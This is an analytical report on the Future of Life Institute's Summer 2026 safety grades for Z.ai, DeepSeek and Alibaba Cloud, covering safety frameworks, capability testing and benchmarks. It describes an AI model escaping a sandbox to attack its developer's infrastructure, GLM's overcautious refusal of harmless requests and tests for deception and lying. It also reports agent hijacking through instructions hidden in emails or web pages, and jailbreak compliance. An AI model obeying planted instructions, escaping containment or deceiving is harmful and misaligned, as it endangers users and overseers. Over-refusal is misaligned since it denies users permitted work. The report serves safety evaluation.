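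In September 2026, the government issued a new version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Version 3.0 includes principles for grading risks and a separate framework for managing AI agents. In the preface, the committee warns that AI is showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people may become unable to foresee or control where this leads.

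So Chinese officials do take extreme risks seriously, at least in writing. But the guidance is not legally binding. It lists loss of control as a danger, but because it addresses the whole industry, it can't specify which test result would make Alibaba hold back the next Qwen model.

China's voluntary Risk Management Standard is less well known but fits SaferAI's scheme better. It has articles on leadership and on identifying, treating and monitoring risks, and it lists loss of control and the misuse of science for biological or nuclear weapons as sources of risk. If Z.ai or DeepSeek published how it applies this standard, it would have the beginnings of a framework. FLI doesn't report that either company has done so.

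### The Existential Safety domain

In FLI's Existential Safety domain, reviewers use four indicators to look for evidence that a company could control AI at least as capable as humans.

The most demanding indicator is strategy. FLI wants a detailed plan for keeping such systems under control, with clear criteria for when the company would halt development. It also asks how the company would prevent insiders from using a superintelligent system to seize political power. Another indicator covers monitoring and control of models inside the company, where a new model is usually first used for long tasks in the real world. The other two cover published research on technical safety and support for outside researchers.

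| Indicator | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Reports an internal plan but has published none | None found | None found |
| Internal monitoring and control | No public plan, but some measures reported in the survey | None found | None found |
| Technical safety publications, 2023 to May 2026 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Support for outside researchers | Open weights, no grants or mentoring found | Open weights and snapshots from training, no grants or mentoring found | Open weights, no grants or mentoring found |

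All three Chinese companies got an F in Summer 2026, as did Meta, xAI and Mistral. The highest grades were a D+ for Anthropic and OpenAI and a D for Google DeepMind, and reviewers found that even these companies had "no explicit safety strategy". FLI looked for a plan that quantifies the risk of losing control and found none at any of the nine companies.

According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the three leaders scored higher only because they had done more research in related fields and given outside researchers more support. The difference in research is large. FLI counts 46 relevant publications from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI, excluding model cards, studies of hallucination and work on making models more capable.

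FLI based its list on one by Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, and FLI's staff added the entries for the Chinese companies. The staff may have missed a few papers, especially in Chinese, but they are unlikely to have missed dozens, so the low count for the Chinese companies is probably real. It also matters because, although a company can do careful tests in private, unpublished research can't help others make their models safer.

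Z.ai has the best case for a higher grade. It told FLI that it keeps records of all internal use of its models for at least 30 days, checks every interaction for abnormal activity, and monitors outputs live so it can automatically edit or replace suspicious ones. Before using a model widely within the company, it requires formal risk management for dangers including scheming and cyberattacks, although the rules are less strict than for a public release.

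If these answers are accurate, Z.ai does much more than its F suggests. But it gave them by ticking options on a questionnaire. OpenAI has published an account of how it monitors its internal coding agents, including which kind of model does the monitoring and what information that model can access. Reviewers have good reason to trust such a description more than a ticked box, because other researchers can check it for flaws.

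Open weights are the Chinese companies' main contribution to outside research. FLI acknowledges that releasing them gives researchers deep access, and it singles out DeepSeek's training snapshots as useful. Anthropic reserves its deepest access for a very small number of testing partners, so a graduate student can study the internals of a powerful model more easily with Qwen than with Claude. The reviewers don't seem to have given this much weight, perhaps because a dangerous model can't be recalled once its weights are public.

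### Is relying on the government "complete passivity"?

FLI's harshest criticism of the three companies is that relying entirely on government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

There is a sensible argument for this. A developer knows what its newest model can do long before any regulator does. If it waits for instructions, it may release the model before they arrive. And officials can hardly write good rules for controlling such systems if the companies that build them don't investigate how to control them.

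In June 2026 the charge fitted DeepSeek best, but "entirely" is too strong, at least for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. FLI itself praises Z.ai for building some proactive safety research into its products and for its measures against threats from internal use. It also credits Alibaba Cloud with disclosing its models' tendencies towards misaligned behaviour more openly than its peers do.

A more basic objection is that Chinese regulation may constrain a company more than its own voluntary commitments do. Chinese law requires developers to register their algorithms, carry out security assessments before launch and label AI-generated content. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Regulators can also suspend a service or revoke a licence, and some offences can lead to prison. Even voluntary standards have force in practice, because regulators refer to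 them when judging whether a company has met its legal duties. The Future of Life Institute conceded in Winter 2025 that such rules make Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some indicators.

Western companies, meanwhile, have been weakening their voluntary promises. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker commitment to delay when needed, which lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. Google DeepMind first wrote that it "would" pause development or deployment in certain cases, then that it might, and its latest framework has no such commitment. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Meta has also softened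 its promises. One of FLI's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

The index gives an F to a Chinese company that never promised to pause, partly because it has no plan, and a D+ to an American company that promised to pause and then withdrew the promise. This is a serious point against the index. The American company's plan may still be better, but its promise to stop now provides much less assurance.

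China's binding AI rules mostly address dangers other than extreme risks, so a developer could comply with all of them without having a plan for a model that resists being shut down. According to the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) summaries for reviewers, no binding national rule in China explicitly addressed the risks of the most advanced models as of June 2026. Local regulations in Shanghai and Shenzhen require extra checks on high-risk AI, but they don't apply to Z.ai, which is in Beijing, or to DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are in Zhejiang province. FLI found only non-binding guidance and speeches about keeping very advanced AI under control, including Premier Li Qiang's statement that AI must remain a tool that humans control.

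The binding rules on extreme risks are currently in the United States, roughly the opposite of what the defence of Chinese companies assumes. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. These laws don't restore the promises to pause, but a framework is no longer purely voluntary for the biggest American companies.

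That could change quickly. Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the loss-of-control risks that Anthropic's researchers warn about, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, Shen (2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought tighter regulation might be imminent because models such as GLM-5.2 were closing the gap with the world's best. Popa noted that Beijing was also considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models.

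Relying on the state would be a much better strategy if the Chinese government made its guidance on loss of control mandatory. A regulator that can suspend a service could force a company to stop even if its competitors continued, and no leading American company still promises to stop voluntarily in that situation. But Chinese developers currently have no binding rules on loss of control to follow, so FLI is right that they need their own plans.

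## Published tests for dangerous capabilities

A plan for extreme risks isn't much use unless the company knows what its models can do. The Risk Assessment domain of the FLI index covers how companies find this out. Reviewers look at the tests a company has run on its flagship model and give no credit for promises to test later. In Summer 2026, the Chinese flagships were DeepSeek's V4, Z.ai's GLM-5 and Alibaba Cloud's Qwen 3.5 Max, and all three companies got an F.

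### What FLI found on the six indicators

This is the evidence that the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers, with the six Western companies for comparison.

| Indicator | DeepSeek V4 | GLM-5 | Qwen 3.5 Max | Western companies with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | None found | One cyber score, which FLI did not count | None found | 5 of 6 |
| Elicitation (drawing out the model's full ability) | None found | None found | None found | 5 of 6 |
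| Human uplift trials on the graded model | None found | None found | None found | 0 of 6 |
| Independent review of the company's tests | None found | None found | None found | 0 of 6 |
| External testing before release | No public mention | None commissioned | No public mention | 4 of 6 |
| Bug bounties | None found | None found | None found | 5 of 6, though xAI's excludes model behaviour |

Mistral is the Western company with nothing to show on any of the six.

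FLI splits the first indicator into five dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming, and manipulation. Of the 15 entries for the three Chinese companies, 13 read "Not Mentioned". The other two are for Z.ai. One is the cyber score. The other, under biological and chemical risk, records only that Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final round of safety evaluations, with no details of the evaluations.

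The leading companies have gaps too. FLI found no manipulation tests for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Meta's Muse Spark, although OpenAI leads the domain.

### What a full entry looks like

OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-5.5 fill about eight pages of its system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a model to describe its abilities and risks. Many measure whether the model can do troubleshooting that normally requires laboratory experience. One has 350 virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which kept them private so that the model could not have learned the answers in training. Another uses 52 laboratory protocols, with three questions on each. OpenAI also gave this test to 12 scientists with PhDs, and their 80th-percentile score of 36.4% gives readers a baseline for the model's score.

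Other tests cover design work, such as writing DNA sequences that particular proteins will bind to. SecureBio and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also ran their own evaluations.

OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" in biological and chemical capability but below "Critical", the top level in its safety framework. The model beat the comparison scores on some tests of knowledge but stayed under the thresholds OpenAI had set in advance for autonomous laboratory and design work.

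A sceptic can dispute nearly every step of this. The thresholds may be too high, or written questions may reveal little about practical laboratory work. One of FLI's reviewers complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't explain how they chose which risks to test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all got only a C+ in this domain. But outsiders can at least examine published tests, whereas for V4 and Qwen 3.5 Max they can't tell whether the company has considered biological weapons at all.

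A company could score above an F by publishing much less than OpenAI's eight pages. xAI got a D- for Grok 4.1 with a short model card. The card gives results on a handful of tests, including public ones such as CyBench (a set of hacking challenges), and compares them with other models' results. One reviewer said the assessment had "gaping holes". Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud could probably run the same public tests fairly cheaply.

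### Drawing out a model's full ability

A low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. The model might have scored low because it refused to answer, lacked a tool it needed, or had only one attempt at a task it would have managed on the tenth. The second indicator covers how clearly a company explains its elicitation, meaning what it did to draw out the model's full capabilities.

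A model's result on a test depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. If a model solves a hacking challenge on 10% of its tries, and the tries are independent, it has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.9^12) of succeeding at least once in 12 tries. A real attacker can usually try again, so the 72% is closer to the risk than the 10%. OpenAI let GPT-5.5 have 12 attempts at its professional-level hacking challenges, and Meta reported results for up to 30 attempts on CyBench.

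In testing, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a Linux computer with hacking software. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reported testing for biological risks with versions of their models that don't refuse requests, and xAI reported doing the same for dangerous uses in general. FLI found nothing on elicitation from the three Chinese companies, which is unsurprising because they had published no evaluations.

Developers that release their weights ought to also test versions of the model trained to be more dangerous, because anyone who downloads it can train one. OpenAI did this in 2025, before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. According to its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, it fine-tuned gpt-oss for biological and cyber tasks and published the results. It did not do the same for GPT-5.5, whose weights it keeps private.

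DeepSeek and Z.ai released the weights of V4 and GLM-5, so this kind of test is more relevant to them than to most companies ranked above them. Neither developer has published a worst-case study like OpenAI's for its graded model. Alibaba Cloud kept the weights of Qwen 3.5 Max private, although it has released many smaller Qwen models.

### Uplift trials and independent review

Two of the six indicators did little to separate the companies, because nobody met them for the model that FLI graded.

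A human uplift trial measures whether AI helps people do something dangerous. Researchers split volunteers into two groups, give one group the model and the other only the internet, and compare how far each gets with a task such as planning or carrying out laboratory work. A trial provides better evidence than a quiz, because a model can answer questions perfectly and still be little help to a novice in the laboratory. However, trials are slow, and the company may have released a newer model by the time one ends.

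That may be why the only trials FLI lists involved older models. Anthropic ran two for Claude Opus 4.6 but none for Opus 4.7, the model in the index. In one of them, PhD-level experts tried to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial of beginners doing physical laboratory work, with several models including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reviewers could see these trials in the evidence and may have given some credit for them. FLI lists no trial of any Chinese model.

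In an independent review, outsiders check whether a company reported its own tests accurately, whether the tests were good enough to find a problem, and whether the results support the company's conclusions. FLI found no such review for any of the nine companies. Illinois will require something similar from 2028, when large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check that they are meeting their safety-framework obligations. The auditor will see unredacted documents, and its fee can't depend on what it finds.

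The Chinese companies couldn't have fallen far behind on uplift trials or independent review, so their F's come from the other four indicators, on which they had almost nothing to show.

### Outside testers, and Z.ai's answer

External testers run their own experiments on a model, preferably before its public release. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI brought in CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, along with private groups such as Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. The longest any tester had continuous access was between two and three weeks. OpenAI gave testers a version without the usual refusals.

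These arrangements fall well short of full independence. OpenAI offers to pay its testers, and they need its approval to publish anything from the period before release. Many OpenAI employees were also using the model before the tests finished, so the tests came too late to catch problems with internal use.

FLI found no public mention of external testing for V4 or Qwen 3.5 Max. Z.ai told FLI in a survey that it had not commissioned any independent organisation to test its most capable model for dangerous capabilities before release.

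Z.ai's answer is among the most useful pieces of evidence on any Chinese company in this domain, because it is evidence that independent testing did not happen, rather than that it went unpublished. Some doubt remains because, under the question's definition, an independent tester had no financial or governance ties to the company, so Z.ai might have left out a tester that it paid. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind both answered "Yes" and explained that they pay testers, so Z.ai could have done the same.

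Z.ai's answer is surprising because external testing had been its main strength. In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) praised Z.ai as the only company that let outside evaluators publish their results without censorship, and for having its model tested before wide internal use. Its flagship then was GLM-4.6, which the Summer 2026 survey form still listed as Z.ai's model, apparently by mistake. If Z.ai answered about GLM-4.6, it contradicted what it had told FLI half a year earlier. It more likely answered about GLM-5, which would mean it dropped a good practice as its models became more capable.

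The last indicator is bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. FLI is mainly interested in flaws in model behaviour, such as jailbreaks, rather than ordinary software bugs. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to bypass GPT-5.5's safeguards on five biology questions. FLI found no public programme at Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

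A bounty would protect users of the companies' own chatbots and paid services. It would be less effective for downloaded copies of V4 and GLM-5, because users can train away the refusals without a jailbreak.

### Why GLM-5's hacking score didn't count

Z.ai published one score that looks like a dangerous-capability result. The technical report for GLM-5 lists a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark that tests whether AI can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. FLI's staff recorded the score but added that it was "not related to risk assessment".

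This may seem unfair, because Anthropic also used CyberGym for Claude Opus 4.7, and FLI listed it among Anthropic's cyber evaluations. Anthropic's version has 1,507 tasks, each requiring the model to reproduce a specific vulnerability. If Z.ai used the full set, GLM-5 succeeded on about 650 of them. That ability would be useful to an attacker regardless of which document reported the score.

A high CyberGym score in a technical report shows customers that the model is good with code, but in a risk assessment the company has to treat the same score as a warning and say how serious it is.

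To turn its 43.2% score into a risk assessment, Z.ai would first have to name the harm it was worried about, such as an unskilled criminal breaking into a company's network. It would need to test GLM-5 with its refusals removed, with good tools and several attempts, and preferably after fine-tuning it for hacking. It would also need harder tests, because reproducing one flaw is much easier than combining several into a working attack. Finally, it would have to say what result would have changed its plans, and ideally it would have decided this before the test.

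Google DeepMind's cyber tests for Gemini 3.1 Pro come fairly close to this. The company sets an "alert threshold" below the level at which it considers a model seriously dangerous. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that threshold, and Google DeepMind reported that further testing showed the model was better at hacking than its predecessor but still below the dangerous level.

Anthropic did less on this point, since its safety framework has no formal threshold for cyberattacks and no CyberGym score would automatically have triggered any action. But Anthropic compared the model with its earlier ones, ran other hacking tests, had the UK's AI Security Institute simulate an attack on a corporate network, and stated a conclusion about the overall risk. FLI was right not to treat Z.ai's single number as equivalent to this work, although a reviewer could reasonably have given Z.ai a little credit for publishing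 it.

### Why the grades fell to F

In Winter 2025, all three Chinese companies were still in the D range for this domain, and Z.ai's 1.50 was better than the 1.18 Meta and xAI each received.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) doesn't explain the change, and the evidence on dangerous-capability evaluations was hardly different. In the Winter 2025 edition, its staff had already written "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3-Max under biology, cyberattacks, AI research and scheming. Z.ai's entries for GLM-4.6 also listed no evaluations, apart from the same remark about releasing the version it had evaluated. The main change in Summer 2026 was a new row for manipulation, where OpenAI and Meta also had no evaluations listed.

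Stricter marking is the most likely explanation for DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud falling from a D to an F. On the Summer 2026 scale, a D means "fragmented assessments" and an F means "no credible assessment". An F better fits a company that has published no assessment, so the earlier D's seem too high. Anthropic and OpenAI also fell, from a B to a C+, and xAI fell from a D to a D-. Only Meta improved, after publishing a much more detailed report on Muse Spark.

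Reviewers may have expected more for other reasons. FLI had added the new American state laws to the evidence as background, including the requirement that large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model. V4 and GLM-5 were also newer than the models graded before, and missing tests are harder to excuse as models become more capable.

Z.ai's fall was much bigger and needs a further explanation. If FLI rounds down, as it appears to, an F means a score below 0.7, so Z.ai lost more than 0.8 points in this domain, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud may have lost little more than 0.3. The most obvious explanation is that reviewers had praised Z.ai's external testing in Winter 2025, but in Summer 2026 Z.ai said it had not commissioned such testing. The drop in this domain accounts for at least 0.13 of the 0.24-point fall in Z.ai's overall score.

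If this is right, Z.ai's F reflects a change in what the company did or reported, while the other two F's mostly reflect a change in how reviewers judged the same lack of disclosure.

### Not published or not done?

FLI's scale defines an F as "no credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled". Missing documents are good evidence that a developer has no credible assessment, at least none the public can see, but they can't show that serious harm is uncontrolled.

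All three companies have almost certainly tested their models in some way, because Chinese rules require a security assessment before launch. The rules also specify what models must refuse, and a voluntary national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to do the assessment for a company's filing. The companies received no credit for any of this in the Risk Assessment domain, because the Future of Life Institute told reviewers that national laws and voluntary standards were "not applicable here".

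That decision was defensible, because a model that passes every refusal test may still be capable of helping someone build a weapon. But it means that "Not Mentioned" doesn't necessarily mean the model was released without any safety testing.

A draft standard from Shanghai comes closer to what FLI looks for. It lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and self-improvement among the high-risk capabilities of large models. It would require developers to set up an evaluation committee, decide what to test, run the tests and write a report with their methods, numerical results and an error analysis.

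The part that says what to test is much narrower, requiring an evaluation only of whether the model makes cyberattacks easier, for example by writing malicious code or phishing emails, cracking passwords or exploiting vulnerabilities. A company that did only what the draft requires would therefore fill in one of FLI's five rows. The draft is also only for a recommended standard, and FLI considers it uncertain whether it would ever apply outside Shanghai, where none of the three companies is based. The government's non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* also recommends regular testing for loss of control, but that isn't evidence that anyone has done it.

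State-backed testing could eventually fill some of the gap. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the institute behind the 2024 industry pledge, invited companies to register their models for safety assessments in June and July 2026. CAICT planned to issue certificates and publicise the results, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. The assessments began too late for the Summer 2026 index.

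CAICT's record suggests some caution about what these tests will cover. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. But ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* pointed out that the May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. In July 2026 the authorities also began building a new benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) said the concerns behind it included data leaks and, again, hallucinations. Both are real problems, but eliminating hallucinations would make a model more useful to someone making a weapon.

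The SemiAnalysis count of Chinese releases shows how widespread the lack of published results is. SemiAnalysis found safety results for 31 releases, but it accepted any kind of result, presumably including refusal benchmarks, so the number with a dangerous-capability evaluation is probably much lower. Of the 31 results, 22 appeared only after launch, too late to inform anyone who adopted the model at launch. Another 13 releases had some safety disclosure but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to them.

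China Economic Review's figures don't include a matching count for Western developers, which also release many minor models without a full system card. The figures therefore can't be used to measure how much worse the Chinese companies are, but they do show that the gaps in FLI's evidence didn't result from which three companies or which three models it chose.

It is harder to tell whether the companies have run dangerous-capability evaluations in private. Z.ai's statement about its "final round" of safety evaluations suggests that it did some testing, but the survey question was worded as if every company had held such a round, with no option for one that hadn't. Z.ai's later decision to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 is better evidence, since the company must have had some reason to think the model was risky. There is less evidence about DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't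 answer the survey.

Private testing would be much better than none, because it could still stop a dangerous release. But outsiders couldn't check whether the tests were any good, and people who build products on the model wouldn't know what to guard against. Companies sometimes have a good reason to withhold details, especially in biology, where a precise account of what a model can do might help an attacker. They could still publish which dangers they tested for, who ran the tests and what they concluded.

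The Chinese company MiniMax, which FLI doesn't grade, recently did part of this. In December 2026 it reported that its new M4 model could chain vulnerabilities to escape from a sandbox (a closed testing environment) and attack the company's own infrastructure. According to Ma, MiniMax strengthened its internal defences in response. It also withheld some capabilities from the public version and said it would offer them to a limited number of Chinese research institutions. The announcement covers only cyberattacks, and it also advertises how capable M4 is. Even so, MiniMax named a danger, said what it had found and changed the release, which is more than Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had reported doing for the models FLI graded.

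## How the models score on safety benchmarks and other measures of harm

Outsiders can test a model once it is released, even if the company keeps its own test results private. Researchers have run the Chinese models through several public safety benchmarks, and FLI gives its reviewers the scores as evidence for the Current Harms domain. In Summer 2026, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- in this domain, their highest grade in any domain. DeepSeek got a D-, which tied for its highest.

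### What the four benchmarks test

The Future of Life Institute relies on four collections of tests. One of them, Stanford's HELM Safety, contains five tests. HarmBench measures how well the model resists jailbreaks. SimpleSafetyTests contains plainly dangerous requests, and AnthropicRedTeam contains attempts to provoke harmful answers. BBQ tests for social stereotypes with multiple-choice questions. XSTest checks whether a model can be safe and still helpful, for example by asking how to "kill" a computer process, which a crude filter might treat as a threat. Two other language models judge the answers, except on BBQ, where only the exact correct answer counts. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

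AIR-Bench 2024 is bigger but simpler. Its 5,694 prompts cover 314 kinds of risk, based on government regulations and company policies. A model's score is the share of requests it properly refuses. The designers deliberately left out harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

TrustLLM, developed by 45 research institutions, uses more than 30 datasets to measure truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. Its overall score, from 0 to 1, is the average of the six.

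The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, runs the fourth collection, a public dashboard on which lower scores are better. It chose tests of traits that don't automatically improve as models get larger, so that a company can't pass off a gain in ability as a gain in safety. There are six:

- Agent Red Teaming measures how easily attackers can make an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) leak secrets or disobey its instructions.
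- The virology test asks expert-level questions that specialists think a model should refuse, because the answers could help someone misuse a virus.
- The calibration test compares how confident a model is with how often it is right, on 2,500 very hard academic questions.
- MASK measures how often a model lies under pressure.
- Machiavelli looks for deception in text-based games.
- TextQuests, which also uses text-based games, looks for needless harm.

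### The Summer 2026 scores

| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-max-preview (Alibaba Cloud) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
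| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

FLI had no scores for Meta's Muse Spark on any of the four.

Qwen had the best HELM Safety score and GLM the best AIR-Bench score. Each led GPT-5.5 by only 0.01, so they were roughly level with the best Western models. Even that is surprising given the companies' overall grades. One FLI reviewer called Alibaba Cloud's benchmark performance "stronger than expected".

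TrustLLM hardly separates the models. Seven of the eight scored between 0.57 and 0.62, and only Mistral fell clearly behind.

The Chinese models look much worse on the dashboard. Claude and GPT-5.5 are well ahead, and the Chinese models are close to Gemini.

| Dashboard test (lower is better) | Qwen | GLM | DeepSeek | Claude | GPT-5.5 | Gemini | Grok | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
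| Agent Red Teaming | – | 75.8 | 90.9 | 44.5 | 41.5 | 68.0 | 90.1 | 90.9 |
| Virology refusal | 99.5 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 42.3 | 84.0 | 99.5 | 43.9 | 100.0 |
| Calibration error | 66.3 | 58.5 | 57.1 | 28.1 | 41.9 | 50.3 | 42.5 | 80.5 |
| MASK | 38.5 | 15.8 | 32.6 | 17.1 | 9.9 | 53.8 | 48.3 | 58.6 |
| Machiavelli | 60.1 | 56.6 | 54.6 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| TextQuests harm | 17.2 | 22.0 | 26.2 | 20.8 | 24.4 | 18.8 | 3.9 | 19.5 |

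Almost all of the 20-point gap between GLM and Claude comes from the first three tests. Their scores on the other three are nearly equal, and GLM did slightly better than Claude on the test for lying under pressure. Qwen and DeepSeek also did better on that test than Gemini and Grok.

The virology scores almost certainly show the share of hazardous questions that a model did *not* refuse, although FLI describes the test as measuring how often a model refuses. The dashboard averages the scores with tests on which lower is better. Mistral, which refused far fewer harmful requests than any other model on AIR-Bench, also scored 100, which would be a perfect score under FLI's description. If so, the three Chinese models refused almost none of the questions. Gemini also refused almost none, and GPT-5.5 refused only about one in six, so this failing isn't specific to Chinese models.

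Calibration may partly reflect ability. If two models always express equal confidence, the weaker one will have the larger calibration error because it is wrong more often.

Qwen's average of 56.3 is also inflated, because Qwen has no score for Agent Red Teaming, a test on which most models did badly. On the five tests that Qwen's average covers, DeepSeek averages 54.1 and GLM 50.3.

### Scores that are easy to misread

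GLM's 0.94 on AIR-Bench looks like the best safety result of any Chinese model, but some of that score may reflect a tendency to refuse too readily rather than an ability to recognise danger. GLM scored only 0.46 on XSTest, where no other model scored below 0.75, apparently because it refuses many harmless requests. AIR-Bench contains no harmless requests, so it can't detect this problem.

Overcaution can't fully explain GLM's results, because GLM also had the lowest score on SimpleSafetyTests, 0.81, and an overcautious model should do very well on plainly dangerous requests. The model may be erratic, or something may have gone wrong when the testers ran it. GLM also refused almost nothing on the virology test. These results suggest that its refusals depend heavily on how a request is worded and don't correspond well to how dangerous the request is.

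Gemini scored 0.00 on BBQ, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 0.96 half a year earlier. Each question has three possible answers, so a model that guessed at random would get about a third of them right. Gemini almost certainly gave its answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read. Gemini's published average of 0.87 leaves BBQ out, and including the zero would lower it to 0.70. Its AIR-Bench average of 0.77 must also be wrong, since it is lower than Gemini's score in each of the benchmark's four categories.

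DeepSeek may have had a milder version of the same problem. *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's older R1 model scored 0.97 on BBQ and 0.87 on HELM Safety overall. V4 scored lower on both, at 0.49 and 0.80, but its average on the other four tests was about 0.89, up from R1's 0.84, mostly because the HarmBench score improved from 0.47 to 0.68. Without BBQ, V4 would be slightly ahead of Gemini, and GLM would come last of the eight models because of its XSTest score.

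The benchmark scores also don't always come from the models whose documents the reviewers read. The grading sheets for testing and safeguards cover GLM-5 and Qwen 3.5 Max, but the scores are for GLM 5.1 and a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max. xAI has the same mismatch. Reviewers therefore had to grade some companies on a mixture of models, and a newer version may behave quite differently from an older one.

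Developers can also train on a public benchmark's prompts, or on others very like them, so a high score on prompts that have been public for years deserves less trust than the same score on private ones. CAISI (2026) found signs of a similar problem when it measured the abilities of DeepSeek's V4. V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's own set, which included private tests. CAISI's comparison measured ability rather than safety, and there is no evidence that any of the three companies trained on the safety benchmarks.

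FLI treats benchmark scores as a minimum, and one of its reviewers said that passing the benchmarks amounts to "basic functionality". This seems right, because most of the tests in HELM Safety and AIR-Bench check whether a model refuses open requests for something harmful. A model that fails is probably unsafe, but one that passes may still comply when an attacker puts in a little effort.

### The US government's tests

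In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1) alongside OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Most of its 19 public and private benchmarks measured ability, but the most striking results were on safety, including tests of how the models handled attacks.

CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

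The second safety test measured agent hijacking. As CAISI describes it, an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them instead of the user's instructions. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' passwords.

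CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. FLI has no indicator for political bias, so this finding does not directly affect DeepSeek's grades.

There are two reasons to be careful with this evaluation. The US government had ordered CAISI to assess Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* also pointed out that CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own machines, so it didn't test any extra filters in DeepSeek's own chatbot. But politics can't plausibly explain the gap between 8% and 94%, and anyone who downloads the weights also gets the model without those filters.

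R1 averaged 0.87 on HELM Safety, above Grok-4 and not far below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its HarmBench score of 0.47 was a warning sign, but good results on the other four tests kept the average high. Reviewers who relied on the average would have had little idea that a common jailbreak could defeat a later version of the model nearly every time.

CAISI hasn't published a full safety evaluation of V4, and its report on the model covers only ability and cost. V4's score of 90.9 on Agent Red Teaming suggests that DeepSeek still has a serious problem with attacks on agents, although Grok and Mistral did about as badly.

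Z.ai fared better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, reported mixed results on safeguards and security. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked. It then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, including V4, but not as long as the closed American ones.

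CAISI also wrote 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

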